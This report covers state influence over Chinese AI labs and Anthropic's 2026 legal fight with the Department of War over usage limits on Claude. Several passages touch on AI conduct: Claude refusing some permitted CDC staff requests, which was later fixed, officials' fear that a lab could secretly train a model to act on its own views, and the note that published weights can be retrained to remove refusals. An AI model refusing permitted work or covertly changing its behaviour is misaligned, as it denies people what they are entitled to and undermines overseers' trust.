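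Much depends on which company in each group registers the model and runs the service. AI services in China, like news services, need official paperwork. When Kuaishou moved its video-generation business, Kling AI, into a separate company in 2026, the plan required the new company to get a telecommunications licence and file its AI models or algorithms with the authorities, where the law called for it. If ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary did the same for Doubao, Wu would sit on the board of the company legally responsible for the model. A chatbot built into Douyin or Toutiao might also fall under his content safety committee, whichever unit trained it.

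The charter gives Wu less control over other safety decisions, such as whether to train a more capable model or publish its weights. His most relevant power there is his say over strategy and investment, where the other directors may be able to outvote him. His strongest rights concern political and social content. Stricter censorship limits what a chatbot may say without making the model less able to help someone attack a computer network.

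### State money in AI developers

In 2026 state investors also bought stakes directly in companies that build AI models. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, writes that state-backed money is reshaping how Chinese technology companies raise funds.

DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, raised more than RMB50 billion (about $7.4 billion) in June in its first outside funding round, according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The Decoder (2026) reports one exception, a state-backed AI investment fund that invested directly in DeepSeek and has voting rights. Liang told investors before the round that DeepSeek would keep building open-source models. If the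 government wanted a model's weights withheld, it would have a shareholder with a vote, though that is much weaker than a veto.

A second funding round had followed by November. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions were among the investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) summarises registration records showing that the state-owned operator China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money and that China Telecom also took part. The investors' joint platform owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so China Mobile's indirect interest is about 1.3%, a little more than the state's share of ByteDance's subsidiary. However, China Mobile shares the platform with dozens of other companies and funds.

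Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion* reports that Kuaishou's Kling AI attracted the same regulator's fund that is behind the shares in Weibo, ByteDance and Alibaba. The China Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund then agreed to pay RMB1.4 billion for about 1.14% of the business (TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026)), 700 times what the state had paid for 1% of ByteDance's subsidiary.

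For that price the AI fund seems to have bought an ordinary investor's rights. Under the terms described in Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), investors have consent rights over certain important matters only if together they account for more than half of the money in the round. The AI fund put in about 7%, so it would need the support of other investors, some of which are also state-backed. Investors can also make Kling buy back their stakes, with 8% annual interest, if it fails to go public by 30 October 2031 or to complete its restructuring within nine months. The restructuring includes the licence and the model filings, so a regulator that held up the paperwork could expose Kling to a buyback.

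01.AI, the developer Kai-Fu Lee founded, raised hundreds of millions of RMB from state-backed investors in October, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). The known terms of all these deals look more like venture capital than like the special management share.

### What the state has done with the shares

There is no public record of a special management share changing a decision about an AI model. Even on content, the evidence shows only powers and intentions, such as Wu's right to approve the editor in chief. No one has documented a particular video or appointment that a state director blocked. By contrast, the White House confirmed that it had blocked US Steel's Granite City plan.

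Sayari, citing a Wall Street Journal report, links China's purchase of its 1% share in ByteDance to the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business. On this account, Beijing wanted to ensure that it controlled the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. But the share is in a Beijing subsidiary, which counts against this explanation unless that subsidiary also owned the algorithm.

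The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because outsiders will probably never hear of it if a director objects to a plan before it reaches a vote. The regulator, Alibaba and Weibo did not answer the Financial Times, and Tencent and Kuaishou declined to comment. The state also has other channels of influence, including Party cells. Sayari identifies ByteDance's editor in chief as Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of its Party committee, so a Party official already held the post over which Wu got a veto.

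### An alternative to crackdowns?

Some observers regard the shares as an improvement on the harsh campaign against technology companies that the government began in 2020. During that campaign it blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, and stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from taking new customers. The penalties scared off foreign investors, and as the economy weakened, officials penalised companies less and bought more small stakes.

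*China's golden tech grab*, a 2022 Oman Observer commentary, argues that a state director lets a company and the government settle disagreements privately, which gives investors more certainty. Its example is Didi, which ignored the regulator's advice to complete a cybersecurity review before listing in New York. Didi raised $4.4 billion in June 2021, faced an investigation within days and eventually had to delist. A 1% holder in a Chinese subsidiary might not have been able to stop the listing, but a state director would have made the warning harder to ignore.

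The dates only partly support this account. Alibaba and Tencent got their state shareholders in 2023, after the campaign had eased. But the state bought into Weibo in April 2020, and into ByteDance while antitrust investigations of the industry were increasing. After the ByteDance purchase became public, investors and corporate lawyers in China told Oster and Osawa that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou would probably be next, as part of an effort to supervise all social media and news. All three had a state shareholder by the end of 2023. One person at Tencent told the Financial Times that the state was "not going away" and that this was "the trend for the future."

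The evidence suggests the shares are more a means of permanent supervision than a truce between the government and the companies. A company with a state director may well face fewer surprises, but the known terms don't limit the government's power to fine or investigate it. If the state objected to the release of a model through its director, the company would also have no public order to challenge.

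## Party cells and state direction in Chinese AI labs

The Chinese state can influence a private company through the Communist Party members who work there, or by having a ministry tell the founder what it wants. Unlike a special management share, these methods may leave no trace in company records. Reporters have documented several interventions since 2025 at DeepSeek and at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Ministries and regulators carried out nearly all of them.

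### What the rules require

China Daily's (2023) English text of the Party constitution calls for a Party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full Party members. The Party has about 100 million members, so a lab with a few hundred Chinese engineers almost certainly meets the threshold.

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress and in force since July 2024, provides for a Party organisation in companies in line with the Party constitution. It requires each company to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, which in practice means space, time and money. The article gives the Party organisation no board seat, vote or veto.

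Article 17 requires a company to ask its trade union's opinion before it decides on a restructuring, a bankruptcy or any other major business question, while Article 18 contains no similar duty to consult the Party. But the Party constitution puts unions in private firms under the leadership of the Party organisation, so a cell can get a say in a restructuring through the union.

Under the Party constitution, a private firm's cell must carry out Party policy, "guide and oversee" the firm's compliance with state law, lead the union, look after the interests of all parties and help the business develop. It must also carry out the resolutions of higher Party bodies outside the company, which approve the election of its secretary. If a city's Party committee wants local firms to treat some technology as sensitive, the secretary can bring that policy to the cell's members, who may include managers.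 Party discipline binds those members personally, even if no law requires the company to follow the policy.

In state-owned firms, by contrast, the Party constitution requires the Party committee to "discuss and decide on major issues" of the enterprise. Lewis and Wang, two lawyers, point out that the new Company Law requires the Party to play a leading role in state-funded companies, including foreign-invested ones in which the state holds a controlling share. Zeng, in *Corporate Governance in China*, finds that Party organisations dominate major decisions in state-owned enterprises. DeepSeek has state investors, but its founder controls it, so it belongs with the private firms.

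The line between the Party and private firms is less sharp than it was. In guidance from 2012, the Party asked private firms to seek advice from local Party leaders on important management decisions. By 2022 almost half of China's listed private companies had written the Party into their charters, up from 5% in 2018.

### What cells do in practice

Nobody seems to know exactly what share of private firms have a party cell. Mainstream Weekly cites figures from the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, an official business association, showing a rise from 27% in 2002 to 48% in 2018. Another estimate is 73% for 2017. Large firms are much more likely to have a cell. By 2020, 92% of the 500 biggest private companies had one.

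Many of these cells do very little, and some owners use theirs mainly to win favours from officials. The effects researchers have measured are mostly on how firms treat workers and the public. Private firms with a Party branch are more likely to sign labour contracts and keep people in stable jobs, and they score better on measures of social responsibility. The cells may not be the cause, since a large, well-run company is likely to have both more Party members and better contracts.

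CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019) reports that from 2015 foreign companies in China noticed Party representatives demanding a say in layoffs and promotions. Some joint ventures also faced demands to give the Party organisation legal standing in their articles of association. In an AI lab, a say over promotions could affect who runs safety testing or content moderation. At ByteDance, Zhang Fuping was both editor in chief and Party secretary.

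Scholars disagree about how far the Party controls private companies. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* describes a structural campaign that Xi Jinping began in 2021 to restore the Party's authority across the economy. A sceptical reply on Cambridge Blog (2022) argues that propaganda hides a more fragmented reality. They disagree partly because Johnson writes about what the leadership wants, while the reply is about what companies experience. A study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (2025) supports a middle position. It finds that rules first written for state-owned firms increasingly affect private ones, and that Chinese companies expanding abroad feel the most tension between Party influence and international business norms.

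None of this research covers decisions about AI models. A cell could plausibly pass on instructions or report a project to the authorities, but no public evidence shows that a cell has stopped or ordered a release.

### Travel, money and chips

The interventions at DeepSeek began soon after its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. That March, The Information reported that some employees could not travel abroad freely, and that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

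The travel limits have since spread. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. In September some executives in AI and chips learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction.

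The legal basis for these limits is uncertain. New State Council rules, in effect since 15 September, let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. That doesn't explain why engineers who have broken no rule need permission to go on holiday. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes separate rules, in force since 1 July, that restrict companies from sending technical staff to work abroad. The approval system for individuals appears to rest on instructions from agencies that the reports don't name, so an employee has no obvious decision to appeal.

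Investors face similar informal controls. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and other regulators reportedly told several private companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, names the start-ups Moonshot and StepFun among them. Regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance but had apparently not yet told the company. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that no Chinese official confirmed these reports. The United States had barred its own investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025 (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*), so the guidance probably affected Moonshot less than it would have a few years earlier.

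The state has also tried to influence which chips DeepSeek uses, with less success. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The training repeatedly hit technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. In July 2026 Chinese media published what they described as a transcript of a meeting in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of relying on Nvidia chips and of China's persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript (Fortune, 2026). If it is genuine, DeepSeek still needed Nvidia chips despite the official preference for Chinese ones. American export controls limit how many it can get.

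Regulators also conduct ordinary investigations of the labs. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude. The concern is presumably that Chinese data would reach an American company.

### The order to undo the Manus sale

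Manus is a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders. It makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. In January Chinese officials said they would examine whether the purchase complied with rules on foreign investment and technology. By then Meta had described the two teams as "deeply integrated", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

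On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the order as a single line that did not name Meta. The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which makes it the most formal of the interventions. The law firm O'Melveny infers that the authorities relied mainly on the rules for those reviews. It also notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, apparently to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore company.

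MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026) reports that Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and expected an appropriate resolution. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the authorities had barred the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China since March, a month before the decision. This gave the state power over a company registered abroad.

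Apart from the Manus order, these interventions were mostly private guidance, and the reports on them mention ministries, regulators and provincial officials but no Party cell. This may be because a cell's work is less visible. But a ministry can also do things a cell can't, such as approving an investment or stopping someone at the airport.

### Content review and severe risks

These measures concerned who may own a lab, where its staff may travel and what equipment it uses. None directly governed a decision to train, release or restrict a model, but they can still affect safety. Travel limits may help keep a lab's secrets from foreign companies, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to meet foreign colleagues working on the same risks.

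The state controls releases most directly through content review, which applies to every company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules also require its output to reflect "core socialist values".

A 2024 technical document, since turned into a national standard, explains how companies should test their models for 31 kinds of risk, mostly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

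A company that fails the test can't launch its service, which is a stricter condition than any American labs face for political content. But a model could pass and still be good at helping someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The test also protects only people who use the Chinese service. Anyone abroad can download DeepSeek's published weights, run them without any filing and retrain the model to remove its refusals.

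Work on severe risks has mostly been voluntary. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments on testing by simulated attackers, data security and research on frontier risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a developer should not cross. It covers risks including biological threats, cyberattacks and models that deceive people. This comes much closer to the American safety frameworks, though its main author, the Shanghai laboratory,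 is a state-backed research institute and not a company under commercial pressure to release models.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, rated seven labs on safety and gave only DeepSeek and Zhipu an F. The institute rewards companies that publish their policies, which partly explains the grades, since a Chinese lab that answers privately to a regulator has less reason to publish. But an outsider can't credit a lab for safeguards it hasn't described. Zhu Guowei and Jiang Baozheng (2026), engineers at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, raised a similar concern in an industry newspaper in August, writing that models were improving faster than the country's capacity for safety governance.

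Moonshot released Kimi K3, a frontier model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and within days stopped selling new consumer subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its computing power. Anthropic, by contrast, had restricted access to Mythos a few months earlier because of what the model could do.

### How much independence is there to lose?

The Cairo Review writes that American analysts often treat Chinese labs as nationalised in all but name. The events of 2025 and 2026 give that view some support. The government undid a $2 billion sale and limited the travel of people it had not accused of any wrongdoing, and it published no reason for either. If officials privately told Liang to withhold a model, his staff might not be free to leave the country in protest.

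But the state hasn't used this power over every decision. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips suggests that officials let the company's engineers overrule them on a technical question, even one tied to the national goal of self-reliance. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* presents the company's June fundraising as Liang's attempt to raise outside money without giving up control. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing must leave labs free enough to experiment with model designs and build a following among foreign developers, because a lab that mostly answers to bureaucrats would fall behind. It also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, so they may not yet have faced the kind of demand the Pentagon made of Anthropic.

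The labs also influence the state. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* reports that Liang advised the State Council, China's cabinet, at a forum in January 2025, and that DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of 30 main drafters of a national plan for data security standards in 2023.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that private labs have wide technical freedom better than the claim that they have no independence at all. But technical freedom is not the same as independence from the government, and no public case shows a Chinese lab keeping to a safety decision against the government's wishes, or trying to and failing. For severe risks, technical freedom has so far mostly meant that companies could decide how much testing to do and how much of it to publish.

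In a conflict with a lab, the government would have the stronger position. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted official guidance, starting with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions. It describes China's answer to the dangers of military AI as stronger state governance rather than letting private labs refuse on moral grounds. The government could also use its power to make safeguards stricter. If Chinese leaders decided a capability was too dangerous to release, they could probably stop every major lab in the country within days, whether or not any of them had promised to stop.

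## Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic openly refused a demand from its own government on safety grounds, which no Chinese lab is publicly known to have done. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a national security risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

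### What the Department had bought

Most of the public facts come from emails, memos and sworn statements that the two sides gave the courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California collected these facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the parties agree on most of them.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

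These two limits didn't seem to worry the Department. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the Department's work.

Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values and refuse some tasks, it runs software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and it requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had a weaker version of the monitoring software. This version couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores it recorded.

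The two disputed limits were terms in the usage policy, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. After supplying a model to the Department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If the Department had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

Training is different because its effects stay in the model wherever it is deployed. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse a task that the contract allows. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. But government lawyers have cited the episode repeatedly since.

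### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's AI platforms. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause (government officials also called it "all lawful uses"), which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the lab's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

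Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, from December until early March. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet do it reliably and that a mistake could be very serious. A better model might resolve that objection. The objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. The government could fairly say that Congress should decide whether the law is adequate.

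On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI with "Hard-Nosed Realism" and instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. The instruction did not oblige any company to sell on those terms, but it left Michael less room to compromise with Anthropic and meant that every other lab seeking defence work would face the same request.

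Both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and weapons, even in democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Their private emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

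### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its partners or any other federal agency.

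He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and to fill them before other customers' orders. Governments have ordinarily used it to get goods sooner. It is much less clear that it lets an official change a company's terms of sale.

The two limits were only contract terms, so an order under the Act could have removed them without changing the model. An order forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been much bolder. Hegseth issued neither order, so no court has had to decide how far the Act reaches.

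On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Department the access it wanted. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, because some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do and others could undermine democratic values.

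### The ban and the two designations

On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a restriction Lin later called a secondary boycott.

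Federal agencies began to comply the same day. The government's central purchasing agency removed Claude from its AI service, and within a few days the Treasury and the State Department were also cutting ties with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it shuts the supplier out of defence work. Hegseth used two laws that define the danger differently.

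Section 3252 of the defence code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left the military open to attacks on its networks. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. The Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The section does not let him bar the supplier from other agencies or stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

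Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The definition does not mention an "adversary". An agency can exclude the supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work. The head of the agency must make similar written findings and normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but can delay both for urgent national security reasons.

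The 2018 law also requires challenges to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic (2026) said the designations rest on different statutory authority. Its San Francisco case covered the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott.

Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, observes that the Department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead chose a rarely used security law.

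### Why the contract was the smaller threat

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that if all the restrictions took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Department, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the value of the whole agreement. The pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its business with other customers, because it could afford to lose the Department itself and Amodei had offered to give up the contract.

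Customers reacted before any judge had ruled. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with weapons. Trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

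Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's broadest threat, a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also told Lin that defence contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. A contractor reading Hegseth's post on 27 February could not have known either fact, and had an obvious reason to be careful.

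The size of the loss is still uncertain. The estimate is Anthropic's own, though the government offered no evidence against it. The estimate before Lin was a forecast, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because growth after she blocked the measures on 26 March did not show what they would have done. The D.C. Circuit was less concerned about the harm, which it described as "relatively contained" when it refused in April to suspend the other designation. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* quotes the court as saying that the extent of the harm was "not fully clear".

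Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat. This kept Claude out of the disputed uses but did not necessarily prevent them, because the Department could turn to other labs, which accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

### The government's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His post contained insults, but also a serious argument about who should control armed force. Voters elect the president, who commands the military, and Congress, which makes the laws that limit what the military may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company adds its own limits to those in the law, a private policy that the company can rewrite at any time restricts decisions that the Constitution gives to public officials.

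Contract limits also need interpreting. Officers might disagree with a company, perhaps during an operation, about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, since the alternative was no exceptions, but an officer who had to wait for the company's answer might see it as a hindrance.

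The government's other concern was reliability, since commanders must know that the tools they plan around will work. Michael's memorandum of 2 March described Claude as a "black box" that a hostile company might disable or alter during a war. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to its models after delivery, the government focused on new versions. The Department needs updates to keep up with other countries, and each one gives the company a chance to change how the model behaves. Government lawyers worried that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to act on its own moral and political views.

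Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might stop the software from working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, reports that media accounts in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

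Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he sees a problem when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on, because the military can then no longer be certain what it has bought.

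These arguments give the Department good reasons to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but weaker reasons to punish Anthropic. A company that openly states its limits and offers to help its customer leave has not taken control of military operations. The government's conduct also undercut its claim of danger. The Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, although by June the administration had used an export order to take Mythos 5 offline.

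The government's side replies that ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sold to the Department. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for harmful government action, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and Lin found that it had not proved this. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked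 the company's ideology when they announced its punishment.

She also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. In her reading, Congress was concerned with covert sabotage, and a supplier that openly disputes contract terms is not an adversary. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models that work as black boxes, which left only its distrust of the company.

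The process was also flawed. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while also negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, which Lin held violated due process.

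Lin found further evidence of pretext in the ultimatum. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and three days later he treated it as a threat. An official who sincerely feared that a company would poison its software would hardly plan to force the company to supply software the military would depend on. Both threats make sense if the real purpose was to obtain Claude without restrictions, but section 3252 is not meant for that.

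Her ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and the boycott, and it stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's ban. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Department can still use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees.

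Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably has noble intentions, but held that section 4713 requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" how a product works, and he reasoned that Anthropic does this when it builds restrictions into Claude.

Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not change his view, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Department cannot keep using an old model forever. He also cited occasions on which Claude had refused government users' requests, and the dispute over the operation abroad. On less intrusive measures, he accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude.

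The panel said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that law is narrower. Both rulings can therefore be right about the meaning of the two statutes. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who may covertly sabotage a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product and so deny its use, whatever the motive |
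| Anthropic's control over Claude | None after delivery, and the Department tests and approves each new version | Continuing, through the training of each new version |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | A violation of due process | Lawful because the matter was urgent, and any breach of the statute was harmless |
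| Result | Designation struck down, along with the boycott, and Trump's ban blocked | Designation upheld |

Both judges reasoned from what had changed by February. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas noted that the Department gave Anthropic the $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Hegseth acted only when the company refused the clause. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without trouble. Hegseth threatened the designation only after the argument became public.

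The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the refusal and the public criticism. Hegseth had promised two days earlier to designate the company if it refused, which supports Katsas's explanation, while Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. Lin also read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided designation by accepting the clause on the last day, but this is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, which offered the company that option.

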